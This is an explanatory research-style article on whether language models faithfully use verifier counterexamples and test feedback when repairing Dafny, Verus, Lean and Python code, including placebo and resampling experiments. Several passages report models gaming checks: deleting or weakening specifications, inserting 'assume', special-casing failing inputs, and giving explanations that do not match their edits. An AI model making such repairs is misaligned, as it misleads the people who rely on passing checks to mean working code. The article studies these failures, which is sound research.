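# How faithfully language models use formal counterexamples when repairing code and proofs

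## What verifiers, proof assistants and model checkers report when a check fails

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or system design meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. A verifier is the software that carries out all or most of the proof. It either accepts the program or rejects it with some evidence of where the proof failed. For decades, programmers read that evidence. Now it often goes into a prompt for a large language model, which returns a changed program or proof, and the verifier runs again.

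Some of the output from a failed check includes a counterexample, a concrete case in which the check fails, but much of it does not. Counterexamples are attractive as feedback because they are exact and because a tool can test whether the repair handles the case shown. However, even a correct counterexample can describe a situation the program never reaches. What a model could learn from a failed check therefore depends on the tool and the kind of check.

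### Specifications and loop invariants

A specification usually consists of preconditions, which state what the code may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which state what it must guarantee about its results. Programmers write these after the keywords `requires` and `ensures` in both Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust. The introductory guide to Dafny has an example method that returns x + y and x − y, with a postcondition that the first result is larger than x and the second is smaller than x. Dafny rejects the method because y could be zero or negative, but verifies it once the precondition 0 < y is added.

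Loops are harder, because a verifier cannot try every possible number of passes. The programmer supplies a loop invariant instead, a statement that must hold before the first pass and after every pass. Hoare logic, a system of rules for reasoning about programs, then reduces the loop to three checks. Wu, Mendes and Abreu (2025), in *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, set them out for a loop with condition B and body S, where P holds before the loop, I is the invariant and R is the postcondition:

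- Entry: P → I. The invariant holds when the loop starts.
- Preservation: {I ∧ B} S {I}. If the invariant and the loop condition hold, one pass through the body leaves the invariant true.
- Exit: (I ∧ ¬B) → R. When the loop condition fails, the invariant is enough to give the postcondition.

An invariant that passes the first two checks is inductive. Preservation has to hold from every state that satisfies I and B, including states the program never reaches, so a statement can be true throughout every run and still fail this check. For example, a counter i that starts at 0 and increases by 2 on each pass never equals 7, but "i ≠ 7" is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and one pass from 5 gives 7. The counter never equals 5 either, but the invariant doesn't exclude that value. Adding "i is even" excludes it and makes the combined invariant inductive.

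A loop invariant can be too weak or too strong. Verus' *Loops and invariants* gives the extremes of `true`, which is usually too weak to prove anything at the exit, and `false`, which is too strong to hold on entry. The Dafny guide has a less extreme example, a loop that counts i up to n with the invariant 0 ≤ i, followed by an assertion that i = n. The assertion fails because the invariant and the failed loop condition together imply only n ≤ i. Strengthening the invariant to i < n breaks preservation, because the last pass takes i to n. The invariant i ≤ n is preserved and lets Dafny prove the assertion.

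### From a program to a solver's answer

Dafny and Verus check a program without running it. They translate the code and its annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these formulas are true in all cases, the code meets its specification. Dafny first translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, and the resulting conditions go to Z3. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, including formulas about integers, arrays and other data.

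A verification condition has the form A ⇒ C, meaning that if the assumptions A hold, so does the conclusion C. Because a solver searches for satisfying values, the verifier submits the condition's negation, A ∧ ¬C. *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) describes the possible answers. "Unsat" means that no values make the assumptions true and the conclusion false, so the condition is proved. "Sat" means that such values exist, and the solver can list them. "Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive, often because the formula contains quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") or multiplies variables together. The solver may still propose values, but they may be wrong.

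The standard definition of a counterexample follows directly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, write it for a program state σ, that is, a value for each variable:

σ ⊨ A ∧ ¬C

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The definition does not require that the program can ever be in state σ. This matters because verifiers work modularly. The verification condition represents a called method only by its postcondition, and a loop only by its invariant. Becker and colleagues give the example of a procedure that sets x to n + 1 but has the postcondition x > n. A main program calls it with n = 2 and then asserts x = 3, which is true in every run. The solver receives the formula x = 0 ∧ x′ > 2 ∧ x′ ≠ 3, where x′ is the value after the call. The assignment x′ = 4 satisfies this formula, but the program never produces that value.

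A check can fail without a counterexample. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* lists reasons why Z3 may fail to prove a true statement, including quantifiers, equalities between sequences that the programmer has to assert explicitly, gaps in the library's axioms, and proofs too long for the resource limit. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) attributes proof failures to code that violates its annotations, annotations too weak for the proof, or the prover's inability to complete the proof.

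### Four kinds of output

The most direct output is the solver's satisfying assignment, a list of values that make A true and C false. The raw assignment is often nearly unreadable, and it uses the variables of the translated formula, which may have no counterpart in the source code.

A model checker explores the possible states of a system, typically a communication protocol or a hardware design, and returns a trace if it finds a state that violates a stated property. TLA+'s *Checking a Model*, part of the documentation for a widely used specification language, describes an error trace as a sequence of states with the value of every variable in each. A trace that begins in an initial state and follows the system's rules is a possible run, so every state in it is reachable. Other traces may include unreachable states. Apalache's *Running the Tool*, which documents another checker for the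 same language, explains how to test whether an invariant is inductive with two queries. The first checks only the initial states. The second takes a single step from any state that satisfies the invariant, so a violation it finds may start in a state the system never reaches.

Some error messages name the failed condition but give no values. Dafny's diagnostics identify the failed obligation and its place in the source (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*), and counterexamples are optional. A typical Verus message is "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body". *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors* (Christakis, Leino and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in Dafny that passes a number and its square to a method `Max` and asserts that the result is the square. `Max` has two defects: its code returns the smaller argument, and its postcondition promises only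 that the result is one of the two. The message, "assertion violation", does not reveal either defect. If a programmer corrects the code, the same assertion still fails, now because of the postcondition alone, and in the verifier's counterexample `Max(2, 4)` equals 2.

In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes a proof in steps called tactics, and Lean checks each one. When a proof fails, Lean reports errors, such as a lemma name that does not exist or a rewriting step that matches nothing, and lists the remaining goals with the hypotheses available for each. For example, if a proof stops at the goal n ≤ n × n for a natural number n, Lean reports an unsolved goal. The inequality holds for every natural number, so it has no counterexample, and the proof is just unfinished. A few Lean tactics search for values that refute a statement, but ordinary errors and unsolved goals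 show how far a proof has got, not whether the theorem is true.

### One state, two programs

A counterexample alone does not determine what to repair. For example, the postcondition for a program that finds the maximum of a non-empty array requires that the result m is at least as large as every element and that m equals some element.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
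  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := 0;        // version A.  Version B: m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The variable m starts at 0 in version A and at the first element in version B. Apart from the range of the index i, the only invariant in both versions is that m bounds the elements processed so far. This holds on entry, when the loop has processed none, and each pass preserves it.

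The exit check fails for both A and B. One counterexample is the state a = [−1, −1], i = 2, m = 0. Every assumption holds in this state because the index is within its range, both elements are at most 0, and the loop condition i < 2 is false. The conclusion is false because no element equals 0. The same state is a counterexample to both A and B because their exit checks are the same formula, which does not include the line that gives m its first value.

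On [−1, −1], version A starts with m = 0, finds nothing larger and returns 0. The state above is therefore reachable, so A's code is wrong and has to change. On the same array, version B starts and ends with m = −1. No run of B reaches the state above, because m only takes values from the array. B's code is correct, but its invariant is too weak. It doesn't require m to equal an element of the array, so B needs a second invariant.

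Yang and colleagues use almost the same case, with the array [−1, −1], i = 1 and a maximum of 0, to introduce ExVerus, their system for repairing Verus proofs. In ExVerus, a language model receives the failed proof, the counterexamples and the verifier's message, and judges whether the states in the counterexamples are reachable. The system then tries to replace or relax the invariant or assertion if they are reachable, and to strengthen it if they are not.

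Becker and colleagues make this distinction automatically by running the program twice. The first run executes the program normally on the counterexample's inputs and checks every annotation. The second replaces each loop or call with one "giant step" that takes its results from the counterexample. Version A fails the first run. Version B passes it, but in the second run the loop's giant step sets i = 2 and m = 0, the loop invariant holds, and the postcondition fails, which suggests that the invariant is the problem. The method reproduced all 16 applicable classifications from earlier work on three small programs. It was much less successful on a larger suite of 24 programs with 247 checks, where it identified 57 cases of wrong code and 14 invalid counterexamples, left 22 cases ambiguous, and could not yet classify the other 154.

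Christakis and colleagues point out that a test built from a counterexample may pass even though the program fails on some other input, and a programmer may then wrongly dismiss the error as spurious. For version B, the argument about where m gets its values settles the question; one successful run on [−1, −1] would not have been enough.

### The repair loop

Systems that connect a language model to a verifier differ in detail, but most of them follow the same cycle:

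1. The model receives the program, its specification and the task, and returns a candidate.
2. The verifier checks the candidate.
3. If the check succeeds, the loop ends.
4. If it fails, the system converts the verifier's output into text and adds it to a new prompt, usually together with the failed candidate.
5. The model returns another candidate, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out.

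AxDafny is a recent example. Before it calls Dafny, it rejects any candidate that drops a clause of the original specification or contains a construct, such as `assume`, that makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. A second language model then checks the remaining candidates for subtler evasions. Each new prompt contains the previous attempt with its reasoning and feedback, plus running notes in which a model summarizes the lessons of all earlier attempts. AxDafny makes at most 20 attempts. Wu and colleagues use a far simpler loop, which marks one suspicious line in the program and requests a corrected version, up to three times per line. The prompt mentions a verifier error but includes no counterexample. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the loop repaired 74% of programs with a single arithmetic bug.

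Breen and colleagues verified solutions to 56.4% of 250 competition-style problems with AxDafny, compared with 11.6% for one attempt by GPT-5.5. Dafny's feedback shouldn't be credited with the whole difference, because AxDafny had twenty attempts and some of the later candidates might have verified without feedback in the prompts.

Older algorithms with a similar loop are certain to use each counterexample. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes an algorithm that checks a simplified version of a system, in which many states are merged into one. In its small example, a traffic light's green and yellow states become a single state, "go". The real light always turns red again, but the simplified one can stay in "go" for ever, and the model checker returns that endless run as a counterexample. The algorithm then tests whether the run exists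 in the original system. If it does not, the algorithm splits a merged state so that the false run is guaranteed to disappear, and checks again.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis applies a similar idea to writing programs. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a tool that fills holes in a partial program. One of its examples is y = x × ??, where y must equal x + x. Suppose the first test input is x = 0. Any constant passes, so the tool might propose 5. A separate checker finds that 5 fails for x = 1, which adds the constraint that 1 × ?? must equal 2 and leaves 2 as the only possible constant. The solver treats every counterexample collected so far as a constraint, so each new candidate must work on all of them.

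A language model has no such constraint, because the counterexample is text in the prompt and the model can return a candidate that contradicts it. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, saw this when they had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, from labelled examples and counterexamples. The feedback was useful, and a system that also had the model reflect on its errors raised success on the hardest tasks in their two collections from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%, compared with standard prompting. But the models sometimes proposed expressions that misclassified strings already in the prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore test each proposal against all the accumulated counterexamples and send the failures back for another try. When the retries run out, the system keeps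 the best-scoring proposal, which may still misclassify some of them.

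## What counts as faithful use of a counterexample

If a language model receives a counterexample and returns a program that verifies, it is natural to say that the model used the counterexample. This can mean four different things:

- Dependence: the repair gets worse when an experimenter removes the feedback, swaps it for feedback from another problem, or replaces it with a placebo, which looks like a failure message but has no information about the actual failure.
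- Blocking: the state in the counterexample no longer breaks the check.
- Mending the defect: the original specification holds for all inputs, and the repair has not weakened any part of it.
- Honest explanation: the diagnosis that the model states matches the edit it makes. "Honest" refers only to this match and implies nothing about intent.

A single repair is enough to check for blocking, mending or a matching explanation, but dependence is a causal claim, so checking it requires comparing repairs from different prompts.

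### Seven changes to the array-maximum program

Version A of the array-maximum program starts m at 0, so it returns 0 for [−1, −1]. The counterexample was the state a = [−1, −1], i = 2, m = 0, in which no element equals m. The table compares seven changes to version A under three checks. The test runs `Max` on [−1, −1] and expects −1. The bounded check takes the 399 arrays of one to three integers between −3 and 3, skips those that violate the precondition, runs `Max` on the rest, and evaluates the postconditions on each result. The verifier covers every array, but it checks the program against the specification in the edited file.

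| Change to version A | Test | Bounded check | Verifier | Blocks the state | Mends the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start m at a[0] and add the invariant that m equals an element | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| Start m at a[0] only (version B) | pass | pass | fail | no | yes |
| Start m at −1000 | pass | pass | fail | no | no |
| Return −1 if the array is [−1, −1] | pass | fail | fail | yes | no |
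| Require non-negative elements and add matching invariants | fail | pass | pass | yes | no |
| Delete the clause that m equals an element | fail | pass | pass | yes | no |
| Assume that clause after the loop | fail | fail | pass | yes | no |

Version B's code is correct, but it fails verification because it lacks the invariant `exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m`. This invariant holds on entry because m equals a[0], and it excludes the counterexample because m is 0 there and neither element of [−1, −1] is 0.

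The special case for [−1, −1] blocks the state. The loop never changes the array, so Dafny can still use the fact that the array is not [−1, −1] when it checks the exit. But the same check fails for [−2, −2], and the bounded check finds an error on the one-element array [−1]. The constant −1000 also passes the bounded check, and only the verifier rejects it, because the program is wrong for [−1001].

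Models do write patches that only special-case the failing input when tests are the only check. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. In one bug, the code for copying a time series requested items 0 to −1 when the series was empty. The developers rewrote the copying method, while Claude's patch only added a branch for empty series and passed every test. The researchers inspected 812 patches by hand and found that about 12% passed all the tests but were still wrong.

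A full verifier rejects such patches because it covers all inputs. The three wrong edits that it accepts leave m starting at 0 and change what the verifier has to prove. For example, if a precondition requires every element to be non-negative, the program is correct for the remaining inputs, although the proof also needs invariants, such as that m is 0 before the first pass and equals a processed element afterwards. A repair that only removes the symptom can therefore pass a verifier only by changing the specification or adding an assumption. The test on [−1, −1] catches all three edits because its expected result is outside the file that the model can change.

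Some changes to a specification are legitimate fixes rather than symptom repairs. In the Dafny guide, adding the precondition 0 < y was the intended solution for the method that returns x + y and x − y. Whether such a change is legitimate depends on whether the specification is fixed by the task or open to revision. If it is fixed, a system has to look for added clauses as well as dropped ones, because a check for dropped clauses alone would miss the new precondition on `Max`.

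### Measuring dependence

Let p(F) be the share of repairs that succeed with feedback F in the prompt, when everything else stays the same. The effect of the correct feedback is

p(correct) − p(control)

and its meaning depends on the control. The simplest control has no feedback. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) uses it for invariants that Z3 has rejected. The fuller prompt adds the condition that failed and the values Z3 found, such as x = 1 and y = 1024, and the rest of the set-up is unchanged. If the fuller prompt does better, the values may be the reason, but the name of the failed condition might have been enough.

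A placebo controls for the length of the prompt and for telling the model that its attempt failed. Swapped feedback also keeps the vocabulary of real error messages. However, it can mislead the model, so comparing real feedback with it may overstate how much the real feedback helps.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, use several of these controls for Lean. They keep the failed proof fixed and vary whether the prompt includes it. The error message is either correct, absent, taken from another randomly chosen problem, or taken from a problem with a similar type of error and a message of similar length. Matching this closely can produce a "wrong" message identical to the correct one, as happened for 37 of the 137 problems in their tests of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

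Li and Li also test a plain request for a correct proof, to find out whether repair is better than starting again. Repairs can depend on the content of the error message without being better than a fresh attempt. Given the failed proof, Qwen3.6-27B solved 40 of 167 problems with the correct message and 27 with a matched wrong one, so its repairs depended on the content. But it solved more problems, 45, with the plain request.

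Even a clear effect has limits as evidence. *Poison Valleys* (2026) notes that in its own code-repair experiment, the researcher controls the information in the prompt but does not observe what the model believes.

### Measuring blocking and mending

Yang and colleagues define blocking with almost the same formula as a counterexample. If A′ and C′ are the assumptions and the conclusion after the repair, the repair blocks the state σ when

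σ ⊭ A′ ∧ ¬C′

An edit can block the counterexample by making A′ false in the state, as the new invariant for version A does, or by making C′ true, as deleting the postcondition does. Because the formula counts both as blocking, most of the wrong edits in the table have a "yes" in the column for blocking.

For invariants, ExVerus tests blocking by copying the loop body into a separate function, with the invariants as assertions before and after it. It sets the variables to the values in the counterexample, and Verus checks the assertions. This test only approximates the definition. Once a verifier has proved A′ ⇒ C′, no state can make A′ true and C′ false, so every accepted repair should count as blocking. However, the test scored some accepted repairs as non-blocking.

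An experimenter can measure mending by restoring the original specification, rejecting `assume` and similar constructs, and running the full verifier. Wu and colleagues build part of this into their repair loop, which inserts the model's corrected line into the original program so that the model cannot rewrite the rest of the specification. This rules out some repairs, such as the one for Version A, which needs both a new first value and a new invariant.

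Unlike the specification, an invariant is part of the proof, and the right repair may weaken it. Yang and colleagues describe a proof with the invariant sum[0] ≤ i, which failed on entry to the loop because sum[0] could have any value before the first iteration. ExVerus changed the invariant to apply only when i > 0, and the proof verified.

Similarity to a known solution is a poor measure of whether a repair succeeded. In *DAISY*, Silva (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to add missing assertions to Dafny programs, and reports that successful repairs often differ from the original assertions.

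### Where the properties come apart

A model might well correct version A by starting m at a[0] without any counterexample, because the mistake is common and the postconditions already state what the result must be. Cai and colleagues have data on a similar question for 404 bugs. They gave each model the same faulty code several times with different batches of tests, only some of which included a test that exposed the bug. GPT-5 produced a passing patch for 172 bugs when the batch included an exposing test, and for 113 of those it also produced one when the batch did not. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 88 and 71, and it repaired another 50 bugs only without an exposing test. The comparison is rough because a single success in any batch counted, and there could be more batches of one kind than the other. Still, a passing patch is weak evidence that the model needed the exposing test.

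A repair can also block the counterexample state but cause a new failure. Suppose a model adds the invariant that m equals an element but leaves m starting at 0. The exit check now succeeds, but the entry check fails, for example on [5], because 0 is not an element. The number of failed checks stays the same even though the edit is half of the correct repair.

With version B, the model may take the counterexample too seriously. If it mistakes the unreachable state for part of a real run, it might decide that m starts at the wrong value and replace a[0] with a very low constant, which makes a correct program wrong. The feedback then has a strong effect on the edit but makes the result worse. An average over many problems can hide such cases, so it helps to report both how many repairs the feedback spoiled and how many it made possible.

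Sometimes the counterexample contains the answer. In Solar-Lezama's example, the missing constant ?? in y = x × ?? must make y equal x + x. For the input x = 1, the expected output is 2, which is also the missing constant, so a model could copy it. For x = 3, the expected output is 6, and copying that would give the wrong constant, so the model has to work out the 2. Removing or swapping the feedback cannot separate copying from reasoning, because both depend on the feedback. To separate them, the experimenter has to choose counterexamples in which the answer does not appear.

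A success rate alone measures none of the four properties. It can't establish dependence without a control condition, and it doesn't track particular states or compare explanations with edits. It measures mending only if the experiment also keeps the specification fixed and forbids assumptions, because otherwise the last three edits in the table count as successes.

### Whether the stated diagnosis matches the edit

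No published study appears to test whether a model's stated diagnosis of a verifier failure matches the edit it makes. Much of the related work on ordinary code compares the diagnosis with the actual bug, which is a different question. A model that deletes a postcondition and says so has made a bad repair but reported it honestly.

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Annotators compared them with material such as the developers' patches and judged 69.3% incorrect. The rate was 57.1% for a system based on GPT-4o and 87.5% for one based on CodeLlama 13B. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

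In one of their examples, the edit also does not match the diagnosis. The bug was in a Java method that searches text, ignoring case, by converting both strings to upper case. According to the model's explanation, the line that compares them would cause a stack overflow for some inputs. But the patch kept that comparison and added a lower-case one, so it would not have prevented the overflow even if the diagnosis had been right. The annotators' labels do not separate this kind of mismatch from an ordinary mistake about the bug.

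*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that stated reasoning is connected to edits. The researchers studied 400 runs of a coding agent with four open-weight models. A language model extracted the checkable claims from the agent's reasoning, about 191 per run, and another agent compared them with the original code and documentation. At least 9.6% of the claims were false. Because 96.7% of the successful runs also contained false claims, the presence of one is little evidence of whether the patch is correct. However, the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to particular false claims. One of these claims was that the code already handled every numbered e-mail field, when it handled only the first two.

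Wang and colleagues then replayed such runs and corrected a false claim just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent fixed the defect linked to the claim in 89.0% of cases. This is good evidence that agents act on corrected claims. However, the correction also supplied a fact that the agent had got wrong, so the replay does not prove that the false claim caused the original edit. The study excludes claims about the agent's own changes, which a test of honest explanation would need.

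A model can also state its diagnosis by writing tests. Cai and colleagues asked models for a patch and new tests that should fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' fixed version. Even when the patch passed the existing tests, 45.7% to 67.7% of the new tests, depending on the model, did not meet this standard. The models often wrote a working patch while misdescribing the behavior it was supposed to restore.

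In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) scored explanations of 12 bugs on six criteria, including a coherent causal chain, and generated repairs with and without the explanations to see whether they were useful. Repairs passed more often with high-scoring explanations, while low-scoring ones could be worse than none. An explanation can therefore affect the edit, but a better pass rate doesn't mean that the edit matches the explanation.

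*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a diagnosis before the corrected proof. The 260,000 training examples include explanations by a language model that had both the broken and the correct proof in its prompt, so the diagnosis and the repair should usually agree in the training data. It is unknown whether they also agree in the trained models' answers. The reported accuracy, which rose from 1.1% to 27.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, measures only whether the proofs compile.

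*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be adapted to verifiers. A language model first reconstructs the intended repair from the bug report and the agent's earlier steps, without seeing the patch. Then, without the bug report, it infers from the patch and its context what problem the patch appears to solve. The system compares the inferred problem with the bug report, compares the patch with the reconstructed repair, and sends any mismatch back for revision. The method raised the share of solved tasks by 7.0 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, to 63.2%, and by 3.6 points with MiniMax-2.5, to 79.4%. These figures don't measure how often the reasoning and the patch disagreed.

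A more direct test would be fairly easy in Dafny, where code, invariants and specifications are usually on separate lines. The experimenter could ask the model whether a counterexample indicates wrong code, a weak invariant or a wrong specification, then record which lines the model changes. If the model diagnoses a weak invariant in version B but edits only the line `m := a[0]`, its explanation does not match its repair.

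## Whether the content of the feedback matters in code repair

A failing test is a counterexample to a program's correctness, as [−1, −1] was for version A of the array-maximum program. Unlike a state from a solver, a failing test always comes from a real run. It can also give the model more new information. A Dafny prompt already includes the full specification, so the model could in principle work out the counterexample itself, but a coding task described in a sentence or two often leaves open details that the test's expected value settles. If the content of a counterexample helps models repair programs, tests should be a good place to see it.

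### Separating information from an extra attempt

Developers of repair loops often compare them with a single attempt, as in the AxDafny results, which confounds the information in the feedback with the chance to try again. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, k attempts solve it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%. A repair loop with five attempts could therefore more than triple the success rate even if the error messages had no effect on the model's repairs.

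Blind resampling gives the model the same number of attempts but only ever shows it the original prompt. Placebo feedback shows the failed program and says that it is wrong, but not how. Together they split the effect of a repair loop into two parts:

p(feedback) − p(blind) = [p(feedback) − p(placebo)] + [p(placebo) − p(blind)]

The first bracket is the value of the information about the failure. The second is the effect, possibly negative, of showing the model its failed program and telling it to try again.

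Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) made an early comparison of this kind with graph coloring in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. The model had to color the vertices of a graph so that no edge joined two vertices of the same color, so any edge between two matching vertices was a counterexample. GPT-4 colored 16 of 100 small graphs correctly in one attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a reliable checker, it solved about 40, whether the checker listed every bad edge, named only one, or just reported that the coloring was wrong. It also solved 40 when it was sampled 15 times independently, without feedback.

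GPT-4 did respond to the feedback. When the checker named one bad edge, GPT-4 gave its two ends different colors 94% of the time, and it did so equally often when the researchers falsely reported a good edge as bad. Although these edits nearly always blocked the counterexample, they were no more likely to lead to a correct coloring. The checker did provide a reliable signal to stop. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it produced a correct coloring for 40 graphs at some point but recognized none of those colorings as correct.

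In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared self-repair with independent sampling on 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems. Both methods produced the same total number of programs, counting first drafts and repairs. With ten drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of independent sampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times. In a smaller experiment, replacing GPT-4's explanations of the bugs with explanations by human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Better explanations can clearly help, and GPT-4 seems to have had trouble working out from a failed test what was wrong with the program.

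### Real feedback against a placebo

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured both brackets separately. The experiment used MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per task and, if it failed, had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- Blind resampling: the original prompt and nothing else.
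- Placebo: the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Feedback: the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the value it returned.
- Reflection: the same feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

All retries used the same amount of randomness. Without randomness, blind resampling would have returned the same program every time. The table gives the share of tasks solved after eight retries.

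| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Real feedback's lead over the placebo was 0.000 at 1.5B, 0.026 (about ten tasks) at 3B and 0.008 (about three tasks) at 7B. None of these differences is significant. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from real feedback, especially at 3B, but showing the failed program hurt more than the feedback helped. The placebo did worse than blind resampling by 0.061 at 1.5B and 0.069 at 3B, both significant, and by about 0.02 at 7B, which was not significant.

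Feedback helped the 1.5B model less than blind resampling did. Compared with the first attempt, feedback gained 12.2 percentage points and blind resampling gained 18.3. Without the resampling control, the gain from feedback would usually count as a success for the repair loop. Of the 164 tasks that the model failed at first, it later solved 69 with blind resampling and 46 with feedback, which also took about twice as many output tokens. The failing inputs in the feedback came from the same tests that Verma used for scoring, so any leak of answers should have favored feedback.

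### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to reproduce or lightly edit a failed attempt it has been shown. To measure it, Verma compared the text of consecutive programs and counted pairs with a similarity above 0.95 as near-identical. Retries were near-identical to the previous program 2–14% of the time under blind resampling and 33–68% of the time when the prompt included the failed program. A near-identical program will often fail for the same reason. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat and, at 3B and 7B, gave the best results of the three conditions that showed the failed program, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling.

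Verma tested whether small models just do badly with longer prompts by adding two solved programs from other tasks, and found no significant change. This is only indirect evidence, because the added programs were correct and did not replace a failed one. Li and Li made the closer comparison in Lean, where copying nearly disappeared when they replaced the model's own failed proof with one for another theorem.

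The penalty also appeared with uncompressed weights and in another model family. The 1.5B model's loss from feedback relative to blind resampling was 0.063 with uncompressed weights and 0.061 with compressed weights. On DeepSeek-Coder models, the placebo did worse than blind resampling by 0.138 at 1.3B and 0.045 at 6.7B. Across all six configurations, the penalty was smaller for models that solved more tasks on the first attempt (r = 0.96). Verma attributes this to better models' failed attempts being better starting points.

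However, part of that correlation arises because a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer left on which to incur a penalty. Dividing the penalty by the share of tasks each model failed at first gives 17% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, 14–18% for the Qwen configurations up to 3B, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B, and lowers the correlation to about 0.6. The two largest models still have the smallest penalties, so the explanation may be right, but six configurations are too few to be sure.

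### Two more placebo studies

Unlike Verma, İşcan (2026) found in *Falsification, Not Exposure* that the content of the feedback had an effect. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept only the 290 model-task pairs in which all eight earlier samples had failed. The model had four new attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both the visible tests and a further set that never appeared in any prompt.

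| Prompt, in addition to the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The placebo was a list of generic bullet points, equal in number to the failed tests but with no information about the task. With the same failed program in the prompt, the model succeeded 26 times when given the failed tests and 11 times when given the placebo, a significant difference. So the content of the feedback mattered once the model had seen its failed program.

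But failed tests only made up for the harm of showing the program, and the models solved 26 cases, the same number as with blind resampling. Only six cases were in both sets, but this may not mean that feedback and resampling solve different problems, because at success rates of 9%, two runs of blind resampling might not overlap much either. Anchoring on code doesn't fully explain the results, because failed tests without the program also did worse than blind resampling. The instruction to write "a corrected, different solution", which accompanied every failed program, made little difference. When İşcan added it to the task without any code, the models solved 23 cases.

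In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo beat the failed tests by two cases, but the sample is too small to conclude much from. İşcan also compared results by how close the best failed program was to being correct. When it passed at least a third of the visible tests, giving the model the program and its failed tests beat blind resampling by ten cases. When it passed none, blind resampling won by eight. This is plausible, since a nearly correct program is worth editing. But İşcan noticed the pattern only after the experiment, and in follow-up tests on nearly correct programs, the most promising kinds of feedback, including execution traces, only tied with their placebos.

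*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a later study, found no advantage from real error content. It tested a 1.5B-parameter model on 40 difficult tasks. A learned controller classified the errors and chose among six kinds of repair prompt. The placebo kept the task and the layout but left out any facts about the failure. The model solved 12 tasks with the placebo and 10 with real error content.

In the same study, İşcan tried to train the error content into the model with a small set of additional weights. After training on 1,964 examples of failed programs with their errors, the model solved eight tasks, the same number as without training. It solved ten after training on programs paired with errors from other tasks. İşcan had decided in advance that real content in the prompt would count as better than the placebo only if the model solved at least five more tasks with it, and the model solved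 no more. With only 40 tasks, this result is not evidence that real and empty feedback are equally good.

### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because all three studies included a 1.5B model. In the first İşcan study, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved six of 47 hard MBPP+ tasks when given failed tests as feedback and two when given the placebo. In Verma's experiment, the same model solved 46 of 164 tasks in each condition.

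The placebo's design doesn't explain this difference well either. Verma's placebo is nearly the same as İşcan's prompt with only the failed program, and failed tests beat that prompt by 26 to 8. Placebos can create false effects, though. In a pilot for the later study, İşcan's placebo left out the task as well as the error content, so almost any real feedback would have beaten it. İşcan noticed this and put the task back.

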